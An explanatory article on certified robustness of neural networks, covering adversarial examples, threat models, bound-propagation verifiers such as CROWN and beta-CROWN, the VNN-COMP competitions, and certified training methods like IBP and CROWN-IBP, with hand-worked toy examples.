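# Certified robustness after randomized smoothing and the verification competitions

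## What does it mean to certify that a neural network is robust?

Certifying that a neural network is robust on a given input means proving mathematically that no small change to that input, however an attacker finds it, can alter the network's decision. A neural network passes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through successive layers of simple arithmetic to produce a set of scores, and a classifier chooses the class with the highest score. Most research on certified robustness concerns image classifiers, though researchers have more recently also offered certificates for language models.

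### Adversarial examples and the defences that failed

The demand for such proofs goes back to a finding about image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to find the smallest change that would make the network give a wrong label of their choice. They succeeded with every network and every picture they tried, and the altered pictures looked almost identical to the originals. They called the results adversarial examples, meaning inputs changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets them wrong.

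Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could barely read them, a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Good performance on noisy test data is therefore no evidence that a network will perform well against an attacker searching for the worst case.

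*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reduced the computation needed for the attack. Its fast gradient sign method uses the gradient to find, for each pixel, the direction in which a tiny change raises the network's error, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the digits when each pixel moved by 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The error rate fell to 17.9% after adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data.

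Stronger attacks soon defeated training against this one-step method, which had looked like a defence. They also defeated defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose inventors all claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of them obscured the gradient, which misled attacks that followed it but did not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of these seven defences and broke six completely and one partially. Four of the techniques, tested by themselves, kept no accuracy under attack.

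A stronger form of adversarial training, which uses many attack steps instead of one, held up in the audit and kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. But nobody could rule out that a better attack would lower this number too. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that a defender must show that no attack can work, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

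Proofs of robustness were attractive because they cover every attack within a stated limit. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) asked whether one could end the "arms race" between attackers and defenders. They trained a small network on MNIST that misclassified 4.2% of unaltered digits, and proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise its error above 35%. That bound was poor compared with the error rates heuristic defences were then claiming, but unlike those rates, it cannot get worse when someone invents a new attack.

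### Threat models and distances

Every such proof holds only for a threat model, the set of changes that the defender assumes an attacker can make. Work on certificates usually also assumes that the attacker fully knows the network's structure and parameters. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Li, Xie and Li (2020) call this the strongest kind of adversary.

Researchers usually measure the size of a change with one of three distances. The l-infinity distance is the largest change at any one position, the l2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, and the l0 distance is the number of positions changed. If an attacker raises the first pixel of a four-pixel image by 0.3, lowers the second by 0.4 and leaves the others alone, the l-infinity distance is 0.4, the l2 distance is 0.5 (the square root of 0.09 + 0.16) and the l0 distance is 2.

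The choice of distance determines which changes an attacker may make. A common l-infinity limit for small photographs is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than eight of the 255 steps of brightness. An l2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), an l2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80 steps each, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. An l0 limit of ten lets the attacker change up to ten positions by any amount.

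All three are imperfect proxies for what people mean by an imperceptible change, chosen because one can calculate with them. The 2018 tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, by Mądry and Kolter, gives the example of a slight rotation, which can fool a good image classifier. The rotation changes many pixels by large amounts, so a certificate for an l-infinity limit of 8/255 offers no protection against it.

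Text needs its own threat models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a token cannot be shifted by 8/255 as a pixel value can. We can still count the changed positions, so l0-type distances are the natural starting point. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model produce output that its developers trained it to refuse. A safety filter is a classifier that labels a prompt harmful or harmless before the language model answers it. Since a filter chooses between labels, as an image classifier does, the idea of a certificate applies to it directly. A model's free-form answer has no single label to hold fixed, so one must first decide what should stay the same.

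### Certificates, and how much they establish

A certificate is a proof that a model's decision on one input stays the same for every change permitted by the threat model. The usual method uses the margin, which is the score of the chosen class minus the score of a rival. If the smallest margin that any permitted change can produce is above zero for every rival class, the decision cannot change. An attack instead searches for a permitted change that pushes a margin below zero. A failed attack doesn't prove robustness, because the search may have missed such a change.

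The certified radius is the size of change to an input up to which its certificate holds. It may well be smaller than the distance to the nearest change of decision, because the proof technique may be crude. A certificate also doesn't show that the decision is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a classifier that gives every input the same class would have a certificate for every input. Progress is therefore usually measured by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a certificate holds at a stated radius. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5, for a classifier with 67% accuracy on unaltered images.

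Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy, which is its accuracy under the best possible attack. Its accuracy under any actual attack is an upper bound. For example, a network might classify 80 of 100 test images correctly. If a verifier, a program that searches for proofs, certifies 30 of the 80 and a strong attack flips 40 others, the robust accuracy is between 30% and 40%. Nobody knows whether the network is robust on the remaining ten images. Better proofs or better attacks can narrow this range.

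A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with either a proof or an adversarial example. Soundness makes a certificate worth having. Completeness is desirable but takes a lot of computation, and many useful verifiers lack it. When an incomplete verifier fails to certify an input, the network may be vulnerable there, or the verifier's analysis may be too loose to show that it is not.

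Some sound methods give certificates that hold with certainty, provided the software is correct. Others rely on random sampling, and their certificates hold with high probability. The main example is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input by majority vote. In most of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues set the chance of a false certificate to at most 0.1% per attempt. This probability comes from the verifier's own random draws, and the limit is the same for every input, so an attacker cannot push the chance above it by choosing an awkward input.

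The word "exact" can mislead because papers use it differently. Cohen and colleagues use it for complete verifiers, while Cullen and colleagues use it for methods whose certificates hold with certainty, including some that are very loose.

### A linear classifier, worked by hand

The certified radius has a formula for the simplest kind of model, a linear classifier with two classes. This classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and picks the first class if the total is positive. The total is w·x + b, where x is the input, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Under an l-infinity limit, the attacker can change every input value by at most ε.

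If the attacker moves value i by some amount, the score moves by that amount times the weight w_i. The most harmful permitted move is a full step of ε against the sign of the weight, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. This lowers the score by ε times the size of w_i. Taken over all the inputs the greatest possible loss is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁, the l1 norm, is the sum of the weights' sizes without their signs. The decision holds as long as the loss is less than the score, and so

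radius = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖₁.

Suppose the weights are (3, −2, 1), the constant is −0.5 and the input is (0.6, 0.3, 0.5). The score is 1.8 − 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.2 and the l1 norm of the weights is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the radius is 1.2/6 = 0.2. If an attacker takes a step of 0.2 in the worst direction, the input becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0.3) and the score becomes 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0, which is on the decision boundary. A step of 0.1 leaves the score at 0.6, while a step of 0.25 lowers it to −0.3 and flips the decision. The formula is thus both sound and complete, because no attack exists below 0.2 and one always exists above it.

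Other distances give different answers for the same input. For l2, dividing by the Euclidean length of the weights, the square root of 14, gives about 0.32. For l0, the input has no protection, because an attacker who may change a single value can set the first one to 0, which lowers the score by 1.8 and flips the decision.

The formula also explains much of the original puzzle. The l1 norm grows with the number of inputs, so a model with many small weights can have a tiny radius. With a thousand inputs and weights averaging 0.1 in size, changing each value by 8/255, which is invisible in a photograph, can shift the score by more than 3. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the effect in a linear model that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, and 99% when they moved each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction.

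### Why a deep network has no such formula

The derivation depended on the weights being the same for every input. A deep network's effective weights vary because it has nonlinear units between its layers of weighted sums. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Whether a unit is on or off depends on the input, and the effective weights change each time one switches.

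A single ReLU unit is enough to make the formula wrong. Let the input be a single number x, currently 0, and let the score be 1 − 0.1x − 5·ReLU(x − 0.2). At x = 0 the unit is off and the slope is 0.1, so dividing the margin by the slope gives a radius of 10. But the unit switches on beyond 0.2, and the score then drops steeply and reaches zero at about 0.39, which is the true radius. A cautious verifier could assume that the steepest slope, 5.1, applies everywhere and certify a radius of 1/5.1, or about 0.196. This is sound, but it is only half the true radius. A verifier can get the exact answer by treating "unit off" and "unit on" as separate linear cases and applying the formula to each.

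With n units there may be 2ⁿ cases. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues worked with 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype system that warns unmanned aircraft of collisions. Each network has only 300 ReLUs, but that allows up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or roughly 10⁹⁰. Their program could still prove properties of these networks because it splits a problem into cases only where it has to, and many units never need splitting. It proved, for example, that a network always reports a clear path when the other aircraft is far enough away. Researchers are still building on *Reluplex*. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, is aimed at the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

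Katz and colleagues proved, however, that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm stays fast on every case as the networks grow. Li and colleagues report that approximating the radius is also hard. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no fast method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius. Verifiers therefore give up either speed or tightness. Most of the field's methods deal with this trade-off by computing limits on the network's values layer by layer (bound propagation), training networks that are easier to verify, or accepting high probability instead of certainty.

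### What may have become of the field

By 2019 the aim and the obstacle were clear, and Mądry and Kolter had ended their tutorial with a call to scale up verification. The field's later course can be read in at least three ways.

Research on certificates may have contracted. The best evidence would be a lasting fall in the number of new papers. A falling share of all machine-learning papers would be much weaker evidence, because the field has grown so fast that a topic's share can fall even when its number of papers holds steady. Other evidence would be that the people who founded the field now work on other things and nobody has replaced them, or that certified accuracy on the standard image benchmarks has stopped rising.

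Or it may have become a niche within formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software. We would then expect a stable set of groups to produce work steadily, tools to improve from year to year, and applications like ACAS Xu, where networks are small and mistakes are serious. The best record is VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020. It needs careful reading because a few loyal teams can keep a competition going after wider interest has gone.

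The remaining possibility is that certification research moved to language models, which could have happened alongside either of the others. To establish this, the methods should descend recognisably from those for image classifiers, the models should be of a size that people actually use, and, most importantly, the threat model should be wide enough to include real jailbreaks, which can rewrite a whole prompt and seldom change only a few tokens. Papers with "certified" in the title are not enough. A proof about a small safety filter would count, but less than a proof about the language model it protects.

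## How does a verifier prove robustness by propagating bounds?

Since a deep network has no simple formula for its certified radius, a verifier fixes a limit on how much an input can change and tries to prove that the margin stays above zero for every change within that limit. Finding the exact minimum of the margin is usually slow, so most verifiers compute a lower bound, a number that the margin provably never falls below. A positive lower bound certifies the input, but a negative one doesn't show whether the network is robust.

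Bound propagation also works for properties other than robustness. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines the general problem as proving that every input meeting one condition produces an output meeting another, or finding a counterexample.

A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two ReLU units:

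z1 = x1 + x2

z2 = x1 − x2

margin = 2.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2)

The original input is (0, 0), where the margin is 2.5. An attacker may change each value by up to 1, so x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1. The true minimum of the margin over this range is 0.5, reached for example at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Because this minimum is positive, the network is robust on this input.

### Intervals

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which keeps one lower and one upper limit for each neuron. The smallest possible z1 is −1 − 1 = −2 and the largest is 1 + 1 = 2. For z2 the limits are also −2 and 2. Each ReLU therefore outputs something between 0 and 2. The worst case for the margin is that both output 2:

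margin ≥ 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5

If each input x_i of a weighted sum w·x + b lies between l_i and u_i, the sum is lowest when every input with a positive weight takes its lower limit and every input with a negative weight takes its upper limit, and highest when these choices are reversed. Equivalently, if the inputs have midpoints m_i and half-widths r_i, the sum has midpoint w·m + b and half-width Σ|w_i|r_i. A ReLU turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u). Computing the limits for the whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice.

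IBP failed here because its intervals don't record which inputs produce their limits. Since z1 reaches 2 only when x2 is 1 and z2 reaches 2 only when x2 is −1, no input gives both. Each further layer adds errors of this kind, and the intervals of an ordinary deep network soon become too wide to prove anything, though a network can be trained to keep them narrow.

### Straight lines

Linear relaxation keeps track of how the neurons depend on the inputs. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, which a verifier can carry through the network as formulas. When z lies between −2 and 2, the line 0.5z + 1 runs from the ReLU's value at −2, which is 0, to its value at 2, which is 2, and never passes below the ReLU in between. Putting this line in place of both ReLUs gives

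margin ≥ 2.5 − (0.5z1 + 1) − (0.5z2 + 1) = 0.5 − 0.5(z1 + z2)

Only now does the verifier replace z1 and z2 with the inputs. Their sum is 2x1, because x2 cancels, and so

margin ≥ 0.5 − x1 ≥ −0.5

This bound is better than −1.5, but the proof still fails. The worst case occurs at x1 = 1. If x2 = 0 there, z1 and z2 are both 1, and the line gives each ReLU a value of 1.5 instead of its true value of 1.

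The general method starts with limits l and u on the input z of every ReLU. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and ReLU(z) = z. If u is at most 0, the unit is always off and ReLU(z) = 0. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and the verifier uses

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α may be any number from 0 to 1. It then works backwards from the margin. Where a ReLU enters the formula with a negative coefficient, as both do in the toy network, the verifier substitutes the upper line, and where the coefficient is positive, the lower line. It replaces each z with its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and repeats the procedure until only inputs remain. The result is a linear function a·x + c that lies below the margin everywhere in the permitted region. If the attacker can move each value of the original input x0 by at most ε, the lowest value of this function is

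a·x0 + c − ε‖a‖₁

This is the calculation for a linear classifier again, now applied to a linear function that stands in for the network.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method as CROWN. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, made the two lines parallel. CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, choosing α this way raised the average certified radius by 26%. CROWN could bound a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

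CROWN also handles smooth, S-shaped activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. If the curve bends downwards over the whole range of z, a tangent gives the upper bound and the straight line between the curve's end points gives the lower bound. If it bends upwards, the reverse holds. If the range includes both kinds of bend, CROWN uses lines that pass through one end point and are tangent to the curve at another point. In the experiments, these activations took about 20% more time than ReLUs.

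### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound divides an unproved problem into smaller ones and bounds each separately. In the toy network, a verifier can split on the sign of z1. Where z1 is negative, ReLU(z1) is 0. Since ReLU(z2) is at most 2,

margin = 2.5 − ReLU(z2) ≥ 0.5

and this half needs no more work. Where z1 is zero or positive, ReLU(z1) is z1 itself and only the other ReLU needs a line:

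margin ≥ 2.5 − z1 − (0.5z2 + 1) = 1.5 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 ≥ −0.5

The lowest value is at x1 = x2 = 1, and this half remains unproved. The verifier therefore splits it again, on the sign of z2. If z2 is negative, ReLU(z2) is 0 and

margin = 2.5 − z1 = 2.5 − x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5

If z2 is zero or positive, both ReLUs are on and

margin = 2.5 − z1 − z2 = 2.5 − 2x1 ≥ 0.5

The three cases cover every permitted input, so the margin is never below 0.5, and this bound is now exact. Two ReLUs have four combinations of on and off, but the verifier needed only three cases because one half of the first split needed no further splitting.

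The lower bound for the whole problem is the smallest of the bounds for the cases. A verifier that keeps splitting until no unstable neurons are left is complete, provided it can recognise combinations of signs that no input produces. If it stops early, its bound is still sound. The choice of which neuron to split next affects how many cases the verifier must examine. A common rule quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound, and a later one computes actual bounds for the few most promising candidates before choosing. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10 networks, the later rule cut the average number of cases from about 510,000 to 208,000.

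A verifier can also split the inputs. If it halves the range of x1 in the toy network and then halves the upper half again, it gets three boxes. Recomputing the limits and lines gives bounds of about 1.17, 0.7 and 0.1, all above zero. Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five each. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and halving every range once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split neurons instead.

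### Reluplex and the reason for the difficulty

Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues used on the ACAS Xu networks, also splits ReLUs, but it delays doing so. It extends simplex, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, and gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property, and may pass through impossible states, such as a ReLU with input 0 and output 0.5. It repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a ReLU into an "on" and an "off" case only after repairing it five times. Meanwhile, it tightens the limits on its variables with the same interval arithmetic as IBP. After it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, this tightening often fixed all the others as on or off.

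Reluplex was a large advance on general-purpose solvers. Given eight simple queries and a limit of four hours each, it solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three and timed out whenever a query needed case splits. Of four general logic solvers, two solved two queries each and the others solved none. But Reluplex took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits to prove one ACAS Xu property for 41 networks, and it timed out on four more. It used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on rounding errors did not guarantee soundness.

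Their proof that verification is NP-complete has an easy half: if someone claims that an input violates a property, anyone can check it quickly by running the network. For the other half they showed that a network can encode 3-SAT, a classic hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three statements with "or", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let each variable be a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or not c", the network computes

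y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

Each clause's y value is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true, and 0 otherwise. With n clauses, the y values add up to n exactly when all the clauses hold. A program that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which no known program does.

The construction must also stop the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1. The extra ReLUs that Katz and colleagues added for this purpose still allow those values. The gap is easy to close by requiring x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) to be zero, because between 0 and 1 this quantity is zero only at the two ends.

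However, real networks rarely resemble encoded logic puzzles, and verifiers have become much faster by bounding each case more tightly or bounding many more cases in the same time.

### Better slopes and tighter cases

CROWN's rule chooses the slope α for each neuron separately, so the slope may be poor for the whole network. For example, the expression ReLU(z1) − 0.5z1 from the toy network never falls below 0. CROWN's rule chooses α = 1, which leaves 0.5z1 and a lower bound of −1. Choosing α = 0 also gives −1. With α = 0.5, the terms cancel and the bound is 0, which is exact. A refinement often called α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step search used to train networks. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the certificate is sound whenever the search stops.

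Splitting exposed another weakness. After a split on z1, CROWN treats that ReLU as exactly linear, but it still looks for the worst input in the whole original box, including the part where z1 has the wrong sign. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this problem by adding the split to the formula with an adjustable multiplier, β. Suppose a verifier is working on the half of the toy problem where z1 is at most 0 and needs the largest value of 2x1 + x2. If it ignores the restriction, the answer is 3, at x1 = x2 = 1, which isn't in this half. Now subtract β times z1, where β is zero or more:

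2x1 + x2 − β(x1 + x2)

Since z1 is never positive in this half, the subtraction can't lower the value, and the maximum of the new expression over the whole box is still a valid upper limit. The limit is 3 with β = 0 and 2 with β = 0.5. With β = 1 only x1 remains and the limit is 1, which is the true maximum, reached at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1.

In a real network every split neuron has its own multiplier, and the lower bound takes the form

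margin ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of [ min over x of (a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c ]

where P and q record how the split neurons depend on the inputs. With β = 0 this is ordinary CROWN. Wang and colleagues proved that with the best α and β, and with the limits on the hidden neurons fixed, the result equals that of a linear programming solver, which finds the exact optimum of the relaxed problem but runs much more slowly.

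The multipliers also make the method complete by letting the verifier rule out impossible combinations of signs. For example, if x1 were between 0.5 and 1, z1 and z2 could not both be negative, because their sum is 2x1. Plain CROWN would return a meaningless bound for this empty case and might never discard it. In β-CROWN, the lower bound of an empty case rises without limit as β grows, so the verifier can detect and discard it.

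Bound propagation consists of matrix operations, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound many cases at once. On one CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN took an average of 118 seconds per property and went through 208,000 cases. An older branch-and-bound verifier that relied on linear programming took 2,368 seconds for about 1,000 cases. It failed to finish 36% of the properties within an hour, compared with 3% for β-CROWN. The older tools' developers measured their times on different hardware, so the ratio is only approximate. Even so, it shows why computing many quick bounds usually works better than computing a few slow ones. According to Brix and colleagues, all the VNN-COMP teams used only ordinary processors in 2020, and by 2022 the top three all combined GPUs with branch and bound.

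Splitting can matter more than the choice of relaxation. On an MNIST network trained against attacks, CROWN without splits verified 1% of 200 test images, while β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound, verified 70.5%. Attacks set an upper limit of 76.5% for any verifier.

### Cutting planes and integer programs

Drawing lines around one ReLU at a time has a limit that no choice of slope can overcome. In the toy network, the two upper lines together allow ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) to be as large as 2 + x1. But the sum never exceeds 1 + x1. One can check this at the four corners of the input box, which is enough because the left side is convex and the right side is linear. Using the joint limit instead,

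margin ≥ 2.5 − (1 + x1) = 1.5 − x1 ≥ 0.5

and the proof succeeds without any splits. Cutting planes are extra constraints of this kind, which rule out combinations that the separate relaxations allow but the network can't produce. The difficulty in a large network is to find useful ones among an enormous number of possibilities. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS are two methods that add cutting planes to bound propagation. On a benchmark of small image networks called oval22, β-CROWN proved 20 properties and BICCOS 25, out of at most 29.

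A verifier can also hand the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets a variable s that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ z − l(1 − s)

These constraints force y to equal z when s = 1 and to equal 0 when s = 0. If the solver allows s to take fractional values, they become the linear relaxation again, with the same upper line u(z − l)/(u − l), so tight limits l and u matter as much here as in CROWN. The solver also splits cases, by branching on s, but its general-purpose algorithms are hard to run on a GPU.

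Current tools combine these techniques. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reproduces the developers' description of α,β-CROWN, which lists optimised slopes, split constraints, both kinds of cutting plane and, for smaller networks, mixed-integer programming with limits from α-CROWN. CORA and PyRAT instead represent the possible values with zonotopes, symmetrical shapes that record how several neurons depend on the same inputs. NeuralSAT borrows clause learning from logic solvers. When a set of splits leads to a contradiction, it records the cause so that it can avoid similar dead ends.

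### Clipping away what is already proved

The main addition of 2025 to α,β-CROWN, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, was Clip-and-Verify. It makes use of the information in a failed proof. Linear relaxation showed that the toy network's margin is at least 0.5 − x1, which is positive whenever x1 is below 0.5. That part of the box needs no further attention, even though the proof for the whole box failed. The verifier can shrink the range of x1 to [0.5, 1] and calculate the limits again. Both z1 and z2 now lie between −0.5 and 2, the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4, and

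margin ≥ 2.5 − 0.8 − 0.8(z1 + z2) = 1.7 − 1.6x1 ≥ 0.1

This proves robustness without any split. The bound is below the true minimum of 0.5, but a certificate needs only a positive number.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, give a closed formula for this shrinking step. If the unproved inputs satisfy a·x + c ≤ 0 and every x_j lies within ε_j of its midpoint m_j, then the new limit for x_i is

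(−Σ_{j≠i}(a_j m_j − |a_j|ε_j) − c) / a_i

The new limit on x_i is an upper limit if a_i is positive and a lower limit if a_i is negative, and it replaces the old limit only if it is tighter. For example, the toy constraint 0.5 − x1 ≤ 0 gives x1 a lower limit of −0.5/−1 = 0.5. Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. It gives the smallest box that contains all the unproved inputs, but part of that box may still lie on the proved side of the constraint. Complete clipping uses the constraint itself to recompute the limits of individual neurons, which is more accurate but takes more computation. Both methods also use constraints from splits on neurons.

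Clipping lets a verifier update the bounds on hidden neurons quickly. Earlier verifiers usually calculated these bounds once, at the start, and kept them through thousands or millions of cases to save time. In a network with three hidden layers, recomputing them in full for one case can take 10 seconds, while updating them after relaxed clipping takes 0.3 seconds.

Complete clipping can greatly reduce the number of cases a verifier must check, but it doesn't always save time. On a benchmark about the stability of neural network controllers, it cut the number of cases by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but reduced the total time only from 115 to 84 seconds and proved the same 40 properties. On a set of database networks, it halved the number of cases but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, because each case took longer. It helped most on a hard problem with a simulated quadrotor,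 where the older version of α,β-CROWN ran out of time after three days and complete clipping finished in about 29 hours.

### What makes an instance hard

The closer the margin comes to zero, the tighter the bounds must be to prove robustness. If the constant in the toy network were 4.1 instead of 2.5, IBP would be enough. With 3.1, linear relaxation would be enough. With any constant between 2 and 3, the network is robust, but ordinary linear relaxation can't prove it without a split or some other refinement.

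The number of unstable neurons determines how many cases the verifier must check in the worst case, and each unstable neuron also adds error to the relaxation. Permitting a larger change widens the bounds, which makes more neurons unstable. In a test on one ACAS Xu network at one input point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 would alter the network's advice, 221 seconds for changes of up to 0.025, and 14,560 seconds for changes of up to 0.1.

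Bounds take longer to compute and become looser as networks get deeper and wider. CROWN's running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the number of neurons per layer, so doubling the width makes it take about eight times as long. Loose bounds on early layers also loosen the bounds on later ones. On MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN's average certified l-infinity radius was 0.026 for three layers and 0.010 for four. Some of this drop may reflect a real difference in robustness between the two networks, but looser bounds probably account for part of it.

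Operations other than ReLU are harder to handle. Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two straight pieces, which removes the relaxation error. A sigmoid stays curved however many times it is split, so splitting reduces the error but never removes it. Products of two changing values, which occur in the attention layers of transformers, need their own relaxations. On a small vision transformer benchmark, Zhou and colleagues verified 61% of instances with clipping and 59% without it, against an upper bound of 100%. Gaps also remain on ordinary image benchmarks. On a CIFAR-100 set, their best combination of clipping and cutting planes proved 131 of a possible 168 properties.

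## Can networks be trained so that the proofs succeed?

Certified training computes worst-case bounds at every training step and adjusts the weights to improve them. The finished network is much easier to verify but usually somewhat less accurate on unaltered inputs.

### Training on the worst case

Training lowers a loss, a number that falls as the network scores the correct class further above its rivals. For two classes and a margin m, the usual loss, called cross-entropy, is

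loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

With more classes, the formula has one exponential term for each rival class. In the toy network of the previous section, the original input has a margin of 2.5, which gives a loss of 0.08. The worst permitted input has a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47. Interval bound propagation (IBP) could prove only that the margin is at least −1.5, which corresponds to a loss of 1.70.

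Adversarial training minimizes the loss on whatever input an attack finds, which may be lower than the true worst-case loss. Certified training instead minimizes a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, though this bound may be far above the true value.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed how to make this work with intervals. Their loss is

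L = κ·ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(ẑ, y)

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, y is the correct class and z holds the network's scores on the unaltered input. The worst-case scores ẑ put the correct class at its lower limit and every rival at its upper limit. With κ = 1/2, the toy network's loss is 0.89. To tighten ẑ, Gowal and colleagues bounded the difference between two classes directly from the last hidden layer, since separate limits for the two scores ignore the neurons they share.

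Training on this loss at the full radius from the start is unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore began with a radius ε of 0, where the loss equals the ordinary one, and slowly raised it to the target or slightly beyond while lowering κ from 1 to 1/2. When they tried leaving out parts of their method, they found that the gradual increase of ε was necessary.

The toy network shows what this kind of training can change. Let a weight c control the influence of the second input:

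z1 = x1 + c·x2

z2 = x1 − c·x2

The original network has c = 1. For any c between 0 and 1, the true minimum of the margin is 0.5, but the IBP bound is 0.5 − 2c. Lowering c to 0.2 raises the bound from −1.5 to 0.1, which is enough for a certificate, although the network is no more robust than before. But its output now depends only weakly on x2, so its accuracy will drop if x2 helps to distinguish the classes.

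Real networks also adapt to the intervals. On CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, Gowal and colleagues proved with intervals alone that their network's error rate could not exceed 68.44% under any attack. A mixed-integer solver with up to ten minutes per image lowered this limit only to 67.96%. At 2/255 the solver lowered it more, from 55.88% to 49.98%.

The method is also fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training, 8.5 for adversarial training and two minutes for an earlier certified method. This speed allowed Gowal and colleagues to train a network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Its certified accuracy at 1/255 was 6.1%, compared with 0.1% for guessing among the thousand classes. But it classified only 16% of unaltered images correctly, while the same network reached 51% after ordinary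 training.

### CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP

The next methods tried to keep the stability of IBP while reducing its pessimism. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP. Running CROWN in full would mean working backwards from every hidden neuron, which is too slow to repeat throughout training. CROWN-IBP takes the hidden neurons' limits from IBP and works backwards only from the output. It then mixes the two bounds:

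m = β·m_CROWN-IBP + (1 − β)·m_IBP

Both are valid lower bounds on the margin, so any mixture with β between 0 and 1 is too. Training usually begins with the tighter bound and moves towards plain IBP as the radius grows.

The CROWN-IBP paper also corrected the account of the 2018 result. Citing direct communication with Gowal's team, it reported that the 68.44% limit required an additional adversarial loss during training. Without that loss, the limit was 73.52% with intervals and 72.91% with a solver. So the strongest early IBP network had already combined certified and adversarial training, a combination that later became standard.

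*Certified Training* (2022) combined them in a method called SABR, which propagates a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole permitted region. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) writes its loss as

L_SABR(x, y) = max over x′ within ε − τ of x of L_IBP(x′, y, τ)

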